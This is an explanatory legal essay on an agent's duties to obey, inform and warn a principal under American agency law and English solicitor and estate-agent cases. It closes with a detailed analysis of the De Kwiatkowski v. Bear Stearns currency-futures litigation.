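# The agent's duty to obey and duty to warn under agency and brokerage law

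## What an agent owes the person it acts for

Agency law governs what happens when one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal), as when an estate agent sells a house for its owner or a broker buys shares for a customer. Much of it concerns agents who cheat or exceed their powers. A different problem arises when the agent is honest but the instruction itself is dangerous.

Suppose a customer tells a stockbroker to sell the funds that hold the household's savings, $200,000, and spend the money on options that will expire worthless unless one company's share price jumps within a month. The order is legal and the customer is of sound mind, but the broker expects the money to be gone in four weeks. Must the broker place the trade? Must the broker warn the customer first, and how fully? Can the customer recover any of the lost savings from the broker? Banks, insurance agents and pension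 advisers face similar problems, as do companies that offer AI agents, meaning software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user. Courts start from the general rules of agency and adjust them for particular occupations.

### The definition and its source

Section 1.01 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the standard American definition of agency. Agency arises when a principal shows assent that another person "shall act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and that person agrees. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, although a principal who knows the relevant facts can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a set of teaching materials, turns the definition into a test with three elements, which are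 mutual consent, a right of control, and action on the principal's behalf. The test does not require payment, so a volunteer who repairs bicycles for a shop and follows the shop's handbook is the shop's agent.

Both parties must be persons, which includes companies but not software. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in this legal sense merely because it carries out a user's orders.

The definition of agency depends largely on the principal's control over the agent. Deborah DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* illustrates this with *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), in which the sponsors of a California ballot measure tried to defend it in federal court after state officials had declined to. The US Supreme Court held that the sponsors were not agents of the state or its citizens, because neither could control how the sponsors ran the case and the sponsors owed them no fiduciary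 duty.

A Restatement is an orderly statement of judge-made law, not a statute. The American Law Institute (2025), the body of lawyers that writes the Restatements, addresses them mainly to courts and aims to set out the law as it stands "or might appropriately be stated by a court", which leaves room for reform. According to The ALI Adviser, the Institute's drafters weigh what most courts have held, where recent decisions are heading, how well a rule fits the rest of the law, and which rule works best. They may reject the majority rule if they say so and explain why. The Institute also concedes in that source that an unelected body has "no special authority" to make major changes in public policy. According to *Restatements*, a library guide from Gonzaga University School of Law, no court has to follow a Restatement, though judges usually give one more weight than other secondary sources.

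Restatements carry more weight in agency law than they usually do. DeMott credits the three on agency, from 1933, 1958 and 2006, with bringing the states' law closer together, and notes that the last other comprehensive American treatise dates from 1914. Seven states, including California, have codified many agency rules, but their courts often reach the same results as common-law courts would. DeMott adds that agency doctrine may differ less between common-law countries than other subjects do. It is therefore reasonable to start from the American text even for English disputes, as long as one checks the English cases.

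### Obedience and care

Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires an agent to act only within the authority the principal has actually given and to "comply with all lawful instructions received from the principal" about the agent's work. Older writers spoke of a duty of "service and obedience". An Illinois appeal court, in a decision archived by the Caselaw Access Project, called obedience to instructions the agent's "primary duty". DeMott treats it as a distinguishing feature of agency law and ties it to the principal's power of control, since a principal would not control agents who could choose which orders to follow.

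Section 8.08 adds a duty to act "with the care, competence, and diligence normally exercised by agents in ...". Agents who claim special skill must meet the standard they claim. The parties can raise or lower the standard by agreement. The duty of care clearly covers how the broker carries out the savings order. A broker who buys the wrong options, or who loses the order for two days while the price climbs, is liable for ordinary negligence.

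The duty of care in section 8.08 probably does not require a broker to refuse a customer's order to put a household's savings into one batch of options. A competent broker would never choose that investment, but the customer did not ask the broker to choose. Whether a careful broker would at least have warned the customer is a separate and much more open question.

### Reading the instruction

Before obeying, an agent has to work out what the principal means. Under Section 2.02, which Open Casebook reproduces, if the agent knows what the principal means by the words, that meaning governs. If not, the agent must read them as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the context, the circumstances the agent has notice of, and the agent's fiduciary duty to the principal. The agent also has authority to do whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, so someone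 who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's account.

In one of the casebook's examples of overreach, a shop owner gives an assistant $5 and asks for a cup of coffee. The assistant buys a $12,000 Italian espresso machine on the shop's account so that the owner will always have good coffee. The assistant probably had no authority to do this, even if the machine suits the owner's taste. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska* (2009), also in the casebook, a son who had signed medical papers for his elderly mother for years signed her nursing home admission forms, including an optional agreement to arbitrate any dispute. The Supreme Court of Nebraska held that he had authority to sign the papers required for admission but not the optional agreement.

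Harm to the principal counts at this stage as evidence of what the principal meant. If a customer who normally buys 100 shares orders 100,000, the order is most likely a mistake, and a reasonable broker would check. If "put it all in" could mean either the idle cash in the account or all the customer's savings, the ruinous reading is less natural. But the customer with the options trade has been perfectly clear, and once the broker knows what the customer wants, there is nothing further to interpret under section 2.02.

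DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, explains why the inquiry stops there. An agent is an extension of the principal, whose task is to act as the principal would presently wish. Some other fiduciaries are substitutes, who decide what would be best for the person they serve. A trustee, who holds property for someone else's benefit, may be a substitute, and a single person can be both agent and trustee. DeMott was the Reporter, or lead drafter, of the third Restatement, so the paper is good evidence of what its drafters had in mind, though hardly independent support for their choices.

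The word "presently" matters because a principal can give new instructions that contradict an earlier contract with the agent, and the agent must follow them even if giving them puts the principal in breach. DeMott writes that agency law enforces preferences that change over time to a degree that other bodies of law may not. So if the customer signed up to a cautious investment plan in January and orders the options in June, the broker must follow the June order despite the earlier plan.

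### Where obedience stops

The duty covers only lawful instructions, so an agent need not obey an order to trade on stolen information. If instructions are unclear, the agent has to interpret them, as above, and should often ask the principal what they mean. An agent's authority can also end. Under section 3.08 it ends when an individual principal loses the mental capacity to do the act, but only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. Under section 3.09 it ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude that the principal would no longer agree. For example, authority under a standing order to buy a company's shares might end when the company admits fraud. Here too the test is what the principal would want, not what the agent considers a good investment.

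Under section 3.10, every agent has the power to resign by telling the principal, whatever the contract provides. The resignation takes effect when the principal has notice of it. It may still be a breach of contract, and the agent may have to pay for that, but no one can force the agent to continue. An agent may not stop acting without telling the principal. DeMott classes silent abandonment as disloyalty and cites *Maples v. Thomas* (2012), in which lawyers for a prisoner on death row dropped the case without notice and a deadline for appeal passed. The US Supreme Court held that they had ceased to represent the prisoner, so their failure could not be held against him. A broker who delays the options order for a few days, hoping that the customer will calm down, has neither obeyed nor resigned.

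These limits do not include harm to the principal. Section 8.09 covers "all lawful instructions", with no exception for foolish ones. According to *Corporate Officers as Agents* (DeMott, 2017), a company officer who deliberately departs from a board directive, believing that he or she knows better, breaches the duty even without a selfish motive and, like any other agent, must make good the resulting loss. Honestly misreading an unambiguous instruction is no excuse either.

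Courts took the same position long before the third Restatement. In a telegraph-era case, also in the Caselaw Access Project, a principal wired an order for barley deliverable in December, but the agents bought barley deliverable in January. The court held that the agents could not substitute something else, even if they judged it more advantageous to the principal, and that the purchase was not binding on the principal.

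California's statutes on employees, many of whom are also agents, support the same conclusion. Under Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2856* (2025), an employee must substantially comply with the employer's directions unless that is impossible, unlawful, or a new and unreasonable burden on the employee. The section has no exception for directions that would injure the employer. The next section, in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2857* (2020), has such an exception for local custom, from which an employee may depart where following it would be "manifestly injurious" to the employer. The legislature enacted both sections in 1937, which suggests that it deliberately left the exception out of the rule on directions. This is an inference from one state's drafting, but it fits the cases.

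There is a fair objection. Open Casebook gives two reasons why people appoint agents at all. One is to multiply their own efforts, and the other is to defer to someone who knows more. A rule of strict obedience suits the first reason and seems to waste the second. The reply is that the principal decides how much to delegate. DeMott makes the point about boards of directors, which can set broad goals and leave the rest to their officers or can issue narrow orders. A customer who wants the broker's judgment can ask for it, and one who names the trade has kept the decision. I find no flaw in that

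 reply where the customer understands the trade. It is much weaker where the customer does not, and for that customer the useful question is what the broker has to say before obeying.

### Four responses to a harmful instruction

An agent who receives the options order can respond in four ways, which differ in how much the agent needs to know and how far the agent intrudes on the customer's decision.

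| Response | What the broker does | What it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inform | Passes on a relevant fact, such as the date on which the options expire | Only facts the broker already has |
| Warn | Tells the customer that the trade could wipe out the savings | A judgment about the instruction |
| Advise | Looks at the household's finances and aims, and recommends what to do | Knowledge of the customer's situation |
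| Refuse | Declines to place the trade | A willingness to lose the customer, and perhaps to breach a contract |

General agency law requires an agent to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that are material to the agent's duties. Sections 8.08 and 8.09 contain no separate duty to warn or to advise. A customer who argues that the broker should have warned or advised them must base that duty on another source, perhaps the standard of care for that trade, the contract, or financial regulation.

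An agent who stays in the role and ignores a lawful order is in breach. DeMott cites long-standing authority that a brokerage agency begins when the customer places an order and the broker agrees to execute it. Before agreeing, the broker can therefore decline the order without disobeying a principal, unless the account contract already requires acceptance. After agreeing, the broker must carry out the order or resign. An agent who carries it out can usually require the principal to cover the resulting expenses and losses.

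### Executing, advising and managing

How much a broker must tell a customer depends heavily on what the customer hired the broker to do. In a non-discretionary account, the customer decides every trade and the broker carries it out. An adviser recommends trades and leaves the decision to the customer. A manager with discretion chooses and makes trades without asking each time. Legal duties usually increase in that order, because the agent takes on more of the decision at each step.

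DeMott points to a 2017 ruling by a federal court in Texas, in litigation over the collapse of the energy company Enron. The court said that a broker's fiduciary duties in a non-discretionary account begin when the client places an order and end when the broker executes it. It contrasted this broker with one who manages the account or acts as the client's financial adviser. On this view, a broker who only executes the options order has no duty to watch the position as it loses value. If the broker had recommended the options or chosen them under a discretionary mandate, the customer could challenge that recommendation or choice.

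An agent owes loyalty whether or not the work involves discretion, so even a broker who only executes orders may not profit by secretly buying ahead of the customer. Courts decide whether the parties are principal and agent by how the relationship works, not by the labels they use. A customer who placed every order personally but relied on the broker's opinions for years can therefore argue that the broker had in effect become an adviser.

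## When an agent must speak up: an estate agent and two solicitors

Even an agent who only carries out orders must pass some facts on to the principal. Under the American rule, in section 8.11 of the third Restatement, the agent must make a reasonable effort to provide facts that he or she knows, has reason to know or should know, if the principal would want them or they are material to the agent's duties. The principal can narrow the duty, and it does not apply where speaking would breach a superior duty to someone else.

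### Which facts the agent must pass on

Facts material to the agent's duties include facts about the agent's own conduct. DeMott gives the example of *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo! Inc.* (2016), in which a Delaware court held that a chief executive may have breached the duty to inform by not telling the board about changes to the pay package of a new second-in-command.

The other test, what the principal would wish to have, can cover more information. A Delaware court, in *In re P3 Health Group Holdings, LLC*, quoted the Restatement on information that the agent "knows or has reason to know the principal would wish to have". Suppose the company in the options order has publicly postponed the product launch the customer is betting on. The postponement has little to do with executing a trade, but almost any customer would want to know about it.

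An agent who fails to think about a fact may still have a duty to disclose it. "Has reason to know" covers what a sensible person would infer from the information in hand, and "should know" covers what the agent would have found out by doing the job carefully. Under *In re McDonald's Corp. Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), a Delaware case on corporate officers, an agent with notice of a relevant fact must disclose it if the agent should know that it may affect the principal's decisions. But the Restatement requires only reasonable effort. A broker who telephones and then emails has probably done enough, even if the customer ignores both.

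Principals can decline certain kinds of information, as a customer might by telling a broker to stop calling with market news. DeMott notes that company directors have less freedom to do this, because their duties to the company limit how far they can shield themselves from what senior officers know. DeMott also explains that the law treats a principal as knowing facts the agent has learned, if they are material to the agent's duties. An agent who stays silent can therefore leave the principal answerable for knowledge he or she never had.

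### A higher offer for a block of flats

The English Court of Appeal recognised a similar duty in *Keppel v. Wheeler and Another* (decided in 1926, reported in 1927), eighty years before the third Restatement. In May 1925 Keppel asked a firm of estate agents to sell a block of flats in London for £6,500, but was willing to consider £6,000. The next day the agents brought an offer of £6,150 from a buyer named Essam. Keppel accepted it "subject to contract", so neither side was bound until they exchanged formal contracts.

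Five days later Daniel offered £6,750. He was a tenant of the flats, and the agents had earlier sent him the sale particulars. The agents told Essam about this offer but did not tell Keppel, and they discussed with Essam what commission he would pay them for arranging a resale. Keppel exchanged contracts with Essam at £6,150, and Essam resold to Daniel for £6,950.

The Court of Appeal held that the agents did not have to keep looking for buyers, but had to pass on any better offer that reached them before contracts were exchanged. It rejected their argument that their duties had ended once they found a buyer whom Keppel accepted. Lord Justice Sargant thought they also had to pass on information from outside sources that could materially influence Keppel's decision to go on with the sale. His example was news that a public authority had earmarked the property for an improvement scheme, which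 would raise the price an owner could expect.

The judges measured Keppel's loss as follows:

- Daniel's offer of £6,750, less the £6,150 that Keppel received, comes to £600.
- Keppel would have paid the agents 1½% commission on that extra £600, which is £9.
- The damages were therefore £591.

Keppel's award was not based on the full £6,950, because Lord Justice Atkin was not satisfied that Daniel would have paid Keppel that much. The agents could not reduce the award by suggesting that Daniel might have bargained for less if they had done their duty. Keppel had not given evidence, but Atkin inferred that he would have considered the higher offer, and put the burden of proving otherwise on the agents.

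The agents kept their commission on the sale. Atkin said that an agent who breached a fiduciary duty would lose the commission in practically every case, but these agents had made an honest mistake about when their job ended. The ruling was generous, given that they had been negotiating a second commission from the buyer.

Information about the market can matter as much as a firm offer. The Estates Gazette reports a later dispute over a London mews house, which the owner put on the market for £1.5 million in June 2001 on an agent's advice. The agent then learned that another house in the same mews was for sale at £1.95 million and did not tell the owner, who sold at the asking price. The next day the neighbour received an offer of £1.8 million. The court awarded the owner damages for the lost chance to get a higher price, though again the agent kept the commission.

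An agent may also have to keep secret a fact as valuable as Daniel's offer. In *Kelly v. Cooper* (1993), which the Privy Council in London decided as Bermuda's final court of appeal, the same estate agents were selling two neighbouring seaside houses for different owners. The American businessman Ross Perot agreed to pay $2 million for one and on the same day offered $2.5 million for the other, which belonged to Kelly. The agents did not tell Kelly about the first purchase, and Kelly accepted the offer.

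The Privy Council agreed that the fact was material, since a buyer who wants two adjoining properties may pay more than the ordinary price. But the information was confidential to the other seller. People who hire an estate agent know that the agent acts for competing sellers, so the contract must allow the agent to keep each client's secrets. Kelly therefore lost the $200,000 that the trial judge had awarded.

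Agents cannot create this excuse for themselves whenever they like. The Privy Council approved an earlier ruling against insurance brokers whose client had made a claim. The brokers obtained an assessors' report for the insurers and then refused to show it to the client. Their arrangement with the client had not allowed them to work for the insurers.

### Two clients who did not ask for advice

Keppel's agents could have done their duty in one sentence, without forming any view on whether Keppel should take the money. Clients who sue solicitors often want more, complaining that the solicitor should have told them the deal was a bad one.

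The best-known English authority against such a duty is another Privy Council decision, *Clark Boyce v Mouat*, on an appeal from New Zealand. Tan (1993) summarised it in *Law Report* for *The Independent*. Mouat, a widow of 72, agreed to mortgage her house so that her son could raise NZ$110,250. The son's solicitor, a family friend, refused to act. A second solicitor, Boyce, acted for both mother and son. He advised Mouat to get independent legal advice, offered to arrange it, and told her that she would lose the house if her son did not keep up the payments. She said she understood and signed. The son went bankrupt, leaving Mouat liable for the whole debt and the unpaid interest.

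The Privy Council rejected her claim, holding that a solicitor has no duty to volunteer advice on "the wisdom of the transaction" to a client in full command of his or her faculties and apparently aware of what he or she is doing. The judges thought such a duty could impose "intolerable burdens" on solicitors. Because the contract did not require such advice, Mouat could not use fiduciary duty to add that obligation.

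Boyce had already told Mouat the most important fact about the mortgage, that she could lose the house, so the Privy Council did not have to decide what would have followed if he had not. The decision should therefore not be treated as permission to stay silent. The judges also held that Boyce need not have told her about the family friend's refusal, because it was not material to the transaction. That is harder to accept, because a refusal by someone who knew the family might well have made her stop and ask why.

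In *Minkin v Lesley Landsberg (Practising As Barnet Family Law)* (2015), the Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to a solicitor hired for one narrow task. Minkin, a chartered accountant, had negotiated a divorce settlement directly with her husband. Her first solicitors told her that the terms did not look satisfactory and set out the alternatives, but she decided to go ahead. After a judge refused to approve the couple's home-made document, she asked a new solicitor, Landsberg, to put it into proper form. Landsberg did so and the court approved it. Minkin later regretted the settlement and sued Landsberg.

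Lord Justice Jackson, who had argued *Clark Boyce* for the solicitors as a barrister, said in the main judgment that a solicitor must carry out the agreed task and give advice that is "reasonably incidental" to it. What is incidental depends on the circumstances, including the client's experience. An experienced businessperson does not want to pay to hear what they already know, while an inexperienced client will expect a warning about risks that only the solicitor can see. Client and solicitor can also agree to narrow the job, preferably in writing. Landsberg's failure to record the limits in writing was bad practice, but the trial judge had accepted that both solicitor and client understood them.

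Minkin argued that even on this narrow job Landsberg should have told her that Landsberg was not advising on the merits, that the agreement might be unfair, and that nobody had investigated the husband's means. Jackson held that all of this was obvious to Minkin, who was financially expert and had already taken advice elsewhere. Landsberg did give one warning, that maintenance would be hard to enforce if the husband moved to America, and Minkin replied that she knew the risks and wanted to finish "as swiftly as possible".

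Lady Justice King added a practical reason. Legal aid no longer covered such cases, and many divorcing people could afford a solicitor only for a single piece of work, such as drafting the order. If that work carried a duty to review the whole settlement, solicitors would stop offering it. This is a good argument against making a solicitor investigate a bargain for a small fee, but it is much weaker when the solicitor has already noticed the problem and needs only to mention it.

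Both clients also struggled to show that more advice would have changed anything. Mouat produced no evidence that she would have acted differently if Boyce had told her to investigate her son's finances. Minkin had already heard the warnings from her first solicitors and ignored them.

### Risks that a solicitor notices on the job

The High Court reached the opposite result in *Credit Lyonnais SA v Russell Jones & Walker* (2002). A bank wanted to leave a 25-year lease early. The lease allowed this on its third anniversary, in August 1994, if the bank gave six months' notice and paid £11,500 by that date. The bank sent its solicitors the lease and asked them to serve the notice, for an agreed fee of about £500. They served it correctly and on time but did not tell the bank that it would lose its right to leave if it paid even a day late. The bank kept asking the landlord's agents for an invoice,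 the landlord let the date pass, and the bank eventually had to pay to get out of the lease.

The solicitors said they had done everything the bank had asked. Mr Justice Laddie tested this argument by imagining that the bank's letter had mentioned a payment of £11,500 but the lease required £115,000. If the solicitors were right, they could have spotted the mistake and said nothing. He thought no responsible solicitor would see the job that way.

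Under Laddie's rule, a solicitor need not spend time on matters outside the job. But if, while carrying out instructions within his or her area of competence, the solicitor notices or ought to notice a risk of which the client may be unaware, the solicitor must warn the client. The warning requires no unpaid extra work, because the solicitor is only reporting what the paid work has turned up. Laddie compared this to a dentist who, while treating one tooth, sees that the next one is decaying. He did not decide how the rule applies when a solicitor reads papers that nobody asked him or her to read.

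Laddie denied that this conflicted with *Clark Boyce*, and the two decisions are consistent on their facts. Mouat knew that she could lose her house, whereas the bank did not know that the payment deadline was strict. *On or beyond the fringe of the retainer?*, an Estates Gazette commentary, nonetheless urges caution about the case because the bank's own letter clearly showed that it had misunderstood the deadline. Laddie also relied on the narrower ground that the instructions covered advice on how to end the lease, so the broad rule was not essential to the result. But Jackson quoted the rule with approval in the Court of Appeal thirteen years later, which gives it more weight.

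It fits less easily with *National Home Loans v Giffen Couch & Archer* (1998), which Jackson also discussed. A mortgage lender instructed the borrower's solicitors to check the title, run a bankruptcy search and fill in a printed report. The solicitors did not mention that the borrower was already in arrears and had been threatened with legal proceedings. The Court of Appeal overturned an award of £78,192 against them, partly because an experienced lender had specified exactly what it wanted to know. One can read the decision as the English counterpart of a principal narrowing the agent's duty under section 8.11. However, the lender's choice of questions is weak evidence that it did not want to be told about arrears.

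### When the fact is that the plan will probably fail

An agent can easily report a rival offer without judging the wisdom of the client's instruction, but warning that the instruction will probably cause a loss comes close to saying "don't do it".

The English cases do not excuse silence on that ground alone. Warning the bank about the deadline would have meant telling it that its current course led to a loss. Devereux Chambers, a set of barristers, describes a case in which a client signed documents hoping to prevent a prosecution. Her solicitors were liable because any competent lawyer would have told her that the transactions were very unlikely to prevent one, and she would not have signed if she had known. The solicitors had to give that advice even though it was a judgment of probability and bore directly on whether the transactions were worth doing.

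The Privy Council's *Pickersgill & Anor v. Riley* (2004) shows a limit of the duty to warn. Riley, an experienced businessman, had guaranteed the rent on his company's 28-year lease. When he sold the company, the buyer promised to cover any claim on the guarantee. The buyer turned out to be a shell with no assets, and Riley had to pay about £56,000. His solicitor had told him that the promise would be worthless if the buyer had no money, but had not checked whether it had any. The Privy Council held that a solicitor must point out legal obscurities and "hidden pitfalls", but that the buyer's solvency was an ordinary commercial risk for Riley to judge. If the solicitor had known that the buyer was a shell, Laddie's rule would have required him to tell Riley, unless the information was confidential.

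Judges can disagree about what counts as a pitfall. In *Reeves v Thrings & Long*, the client was buying a hotel under a contract with a troublesome provision on access. Sir Thomas Bingham, dissenting, thought the solicitor had to draw the client's attention to any pitfall in the contract. According to the Estates Gazette summary, the majority held that the solicitor had to explain the legal position clearly, but not its commercial importance.

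The distinction between facts and wisdom is therefore a weaker guide than whether the agent knows, or should know from doing the job, something important that the client probably does not. In the options order, "you lose everything if the price has not jumped within a month" describes how the product works, and a customer who has never bought an option may need to hear it as much as the bank needed to hear about the deadline. "I doubt that the price will jump" is an opinion about the bet, closer to a view on whether Mouat's son would repay. "Most people who buy options like these lose their money", if true, is a fact that a regular trader already knows and a novice may not. On Jackson's reasoning, the agent should tell the novice. The customer still makes the decision, and if they repeat the order, the duty to obey applies as before.

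The solicitors' cases need care when applied to brokers. Riley's solicitor could leave commercial risk to the client because a solicitor's expertise is in law, but a stockbroker is supposed to understand market risk. A broker who stays silent about that risk cannot say it was outside the broker's competence, and has to argue instead that the customer hired the broker only to place the trade.

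## A broker and a ruinous currency bet: De Kwiatkowski v. Bear Stearns

A customer who had lost $215 million sued Bear Stearns, then one of the largest US investment banks. The firm argued that its job had been to place his trades, not to advise him. It won on appeal to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Judge Jacobs's (2002) opinion in *Henryk De Kwiatkowski v. Bear, Stearns & Co., Inc* overturned a jury's award of $111.5 million, which the trial judge had defended in a long opinion. The two judges agreed on nearly all the facts but disagreed about what a broker owes a customer who makes his own trading decisions.

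### The bet

Henryk de Kwiatkowski was a Polish-born businessman who made his fortune leasing and selling aircraft. He believed the US dollar would rise in the long run and bet on it with currency futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a currency at a set price on a later date. He sold futures on foreign currencies, so he gained when the dollar rose against them and lost when it fell.

De Kwiatkowski traded on margin, putting up well under 10% of the value of his contracts as security, but his profits and losses reflected their full value. Bear Stearns added each day's profit to his security and deducted each day's loss. When the security ran low, he faced a margin call and had to deposit more money or close some contracts.

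In the autumn of 1994 De Kwiatkowski built up 65,000 contracts with a face value of $6.5 billion, so a 1% fall in the dollar would cost him about $65 million. In some currencies he held 30% of all open contracts on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. David Schoenthal, who ran Bear Stearns's foreign exchange business, testified that the position was more than six times larger than any other he had seen there in 27 years.

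Kwiatkowski was an experienced currency trader. He had lost nearly $70 million on currencies at another bank in 1990, and had made $219 million at Bear Stearns in about four months in 1992 and 1993. His futures account was non-discretionary throughout, so Bear Stearns made only the trades he ordered. When he opened it in January 1991, he declared a net worth of more than $100 million and signed several warnings that futures trading was "highly speculative", that he might find it impossible to close a position, and that he could lose more than he had put up. The warnings also advised him to review his exposure constantly and to risk only what he could afford to lose.

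Bear Stearns did much more for Kwiatkowski than take his orders. It handled his business through a group for very wealthy clients, who could consult the firm's executives and economists. His broker, Albert Sabini, often spoke to him several times a day. The table lists the main events and follows Kwiatkowski's account where the evidence conflicted, as the appeals court had to.

| Date | What happened | What Bear Stearns staff told him |
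| --- | --- | --- |
| October and November 1994 | He builds the $6.5 billion position | Sabini says it is time to buy the dollar. A report by the chief economist, Wayne Angell, calls the dollar undervalued |
| Early December | He renews the contracts for another three months | Schoenthal and Sabini advise him to leave the exchange for the larger over-the-counter market, where big trades attract less notice. He moves half |
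| 21 December | His profit reaches $228 million | |
| 28 December | He loses $112 million in a day | Schoenthal and Sabini advise against selling in a thin holiday market. He recovers about $50 million the next day |
| 9 January 1995 | He loses $98 million in a day | Angell says the dollar will bounce back |
| 19 January | He loses $70 million in a day, but is still $34 million ahead | |
| February | The dollar weakens, and he tells the firm to meet margin calls by closing contracts | Two futures salesmen downgrade the dollar to "negative" in a monthly report. He says he never received it |
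| Friday 3 March | The dollar falls sharply and he considers selling everything | Schoenthal and Sabini advise waiting, because trading is thin on Friday afternoons and the market may improve |
| 5 and 6 March | He closes the last contracts, with a net loss of $215 million since October | Schoenthal telephones through the day for approval of each sale |

From the peak in December to the end, his position had worsened by $443 million in less than eleven weeks.

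Bear Stearns protected itself as the position grew. Its executive committee took over supervision of the account and raised the security it required to $300 million. Judge Marrero, who presided at the trial, recorded in *De Kwiatkowski v. Bear Stearns & Co., Inc* (2000) that staff came in over a holiday weekend in February in case they had to sell the position. Kwiatkowski said he had not known that the firm was so worried. But after the January losses, Sabini had also asked Kwiatkowski's accountant to urge him to cut the position. Kwiatkowski then sold the rest of his yen contracts and kept his bets against the franc and the mark.

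### The trial judge's case for liability

At trial, Kwiatkowski argued mainly that Bear Stearns should have warned him about the special risks of so large a position, passed on its gloomier forecasts, and advised him to sell well before March, or at the latest on Friday 3 March. He did not claim that the firm had mishandled an order or traded without permission. In May 2000 the jury found the firm negligent but rejected his separate claim for breach of fiduciary duty. It cleared Sabini on both claims. With interest, the award came to $164.5 million.

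Bear Stearns asked Marrero to set the verdict aside, arguing that it had no duty to advise the holder of a non-discretionary account. Marrero accepted that a broker's job ordinarily ends when the trade is complete, and wrote that if nothing else mattered the case would be a "slam dunk" for the firm. But negligence law requires people to take reasonable care even when no contract requires it, and he thought a jury could decide what reasonable care required of a broker in such unusual circumstances.

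He gave four grounds for upholding the verdict. One was that the relationship was too unusual for the ordinary rule. Sabini sometimes spoke to Kwiatkowski 20 or 30 times a day and earned about half his commissions from him, and as many as 20 employees were monitoring the accounts. Another was that the firm had in practice become Kwiatkowski's adviser, because its staff had given him opinions on when to buy, which market to use and when not to sell.

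Marrero also thought the jury could find Bear Stearns at fault even if it was only an ordinary broker. The new position was four times the size of Kwiatkowski's previous largest, but Sabini did no new analysis of its risks. The committees that approved it considered only how much security the firm needed to protect itself. Staff had sent Kwiatkowski optimistic research but then failed to send him pessimistic research. Finally, the firm had to act carefully once it began helping with the March sales. An expert testified that Sunday afternoon in New York, when only the small Australian and New Zealand markets are open, was the worst time to sell a position of that size.

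Marrero argued that the lack of a contractual promise should not settle the matter. He imagined a hotel whose most valued guest gets drunk and climbs onto a high window ledge. The manager watches, or even encourages the guest. If the guest falls, the hotel cannot defend itself by saying that no contract required it to intervene.

The comparison partly fits, because the firm earned large fees from the position and encouraged it. But it fails on the most important fact, because the guest is drunk, while Marrero himself found that Kwiatkowski was a sophisticated investor, "fully aware" of the large risks he was taking.

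The securities industry feared that any customer who lost money would now sue over some fact the broker had not mentioned. Marrero replied that few people bet $6.5 billion and that such a case would rarely recur. But elsewhere in the opinion he wrote that the firm's conduct would have been equally wrongful if hundreds of dollars had been at stake, which is hard to reconcile with that reply. If the amount does not matter, the ruling could apply to a great many customers.

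### Why the appeals court reversed

The three appeal judges unanimously ordered the case dismissed. Jacobs began with the trade-by-trade rule, which neither side disputed and which a federal court in Texas later repeated in the Enron litigation. The broker must carry out each order diligently and competently, and must give honest and complete information if it recommends the purchase or sale. Once the trade is done, the broker need not volunteer news or warnings about the investment.

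Under this rule, Marrero's argument about reasonable care fails. A broker must perform the tasks it has accepted with care, but the duty of care does not add new tasks. Marrero had told the jury to compare Bear Stearns with a reasonable broker in the same circumstances. Jacobs held that in an ordinary non-discretionary account, failing to offer advice between trades cannot be negligence, so the jury had nothing to compare.

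Kwiatkowski replied that his account was not ordinary, because Bear Stearns had become his adviser and he had come to rely on it. Jacobs accepted that the firm had given him plenty of advice and that he had acted on some of it. But brokers routinely give advice, and giving it once does not create a duty to give it again. Kwiatkowski had bargained for access to the firm's experts, but he had also signed agreements making him solely responsible for his investments. When advised to move his contracts off the exchange, he moved only half of them, which suggested that he was still making his own decisions.

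Jacobs relied on older cases that give practical reasons for the rule. A broker with thousands of customers could not tell each of them every fact that might affect their holdings. If it had to, a customer who lost money could recover by finding one fact the broker had not passed on and testifying, with hindsight, that it would have made a difference. A broker is still liable for advice that was careless when given.

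The law does impose wider duties in what the cases call "special circumstances". Jacobs confined these to facts that make the customer dependent on the broker. He gave three examples:

- a customer with impaired faculties
- a customer whose relationship with the broker is closer than an ordinary business one
- a customer who understands so little that the broker in effect controls the account.

Marrero had treated the size of the account and the constant attention from senior staff as special circumstances. Jacobs thought De Kwiatkowski's wealth, experience and "gluttonous appetite for risk" weighed against that finding. He noted that regulators at the time also relaxed some protections for the very rich. Commodity brokers, for example, could skip certain risk disclosures for individuals with more than $10 million in assets.

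Bear Stearns's internal rules did not help Kwiatkowski either. Sabini had testified that the firm followed a rule he understood to require a new risk analysis whenever a customer's position changed materially. Jacobs said that breaking an internal rule might be evidence of carelessness where a duty already exists, but cannot create the duty. Otherwise the firms with the strictest rules would face the most liability, which would give firms a reason to adopt weaker ones.

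The court also held that further risk warnings would have made no difference. By 19 January Kwiatkowski had suffered three enormous losses in about three weeks and could still have quit with a profit of $34 million. Jacobs thought that by then he knew the risks from experience better than anyone at the firm could have described them. Rosen (2002) reports in *The Kwiatkowski Decision*, a lawyer's commentary on the case, that when asked at trial why he had not sold after the January losses, Kwiatkowski answered, "I'm not a running type." The court called it "pure speculation" that the February report, a single long-term forecast, would have made him cautious.

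The remaining issue was the advice to wait, given on Friday 3 March. Kwiatkowski's expert calculated that selling that day would have saved $53 million, and that selling on the Wednesday and Thursday would have saved $116.5 million. But those figures rely on hindsight, since nobody at Bear Stearns knew that the dollar was about to fall. An honest opinion about the market that turns out to be wrong is not negligence.

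### How far the decision reaches

The causation point is the most convincing part of the opinion, and it would have defeated the claim about risk warnings on its own. Kwiatkowski, like Mouat, the widow who mortgaged her house for her son, already knew the main danger. The court did not have to decide what a broker owes a customer who doesn't know that a trade can wipe out their savings. But it stated the trade-by-trade rule for non-discretionary accounts in general, so small investors have to overcome it too.

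The rule is hardest to defend for the February report. The test in American agency law is whether the principal would wish to have the information, and Kwiatkowski, with billions of dollars riding on the currency, would surely have wanted to know that his own broker's staff had become pessimistic about it. The report also did not clearly fall between trades, because from the middle of February he was approving sales to meet margin calls, and a negative forecast was relevant to how many contracts he should sell. The court's stronger argument is that he would have carried on even if he had been told about the report.

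Rosen argues that the decision applies equally to shares, options and other financial products, and that courts in most states should follow it. Rosen had written a brief for the securities industry urging the court to reverse, so the argument is partly advocacy. But Jacobs drew on decisions from many states, and little in the reasoning depends on currencies.

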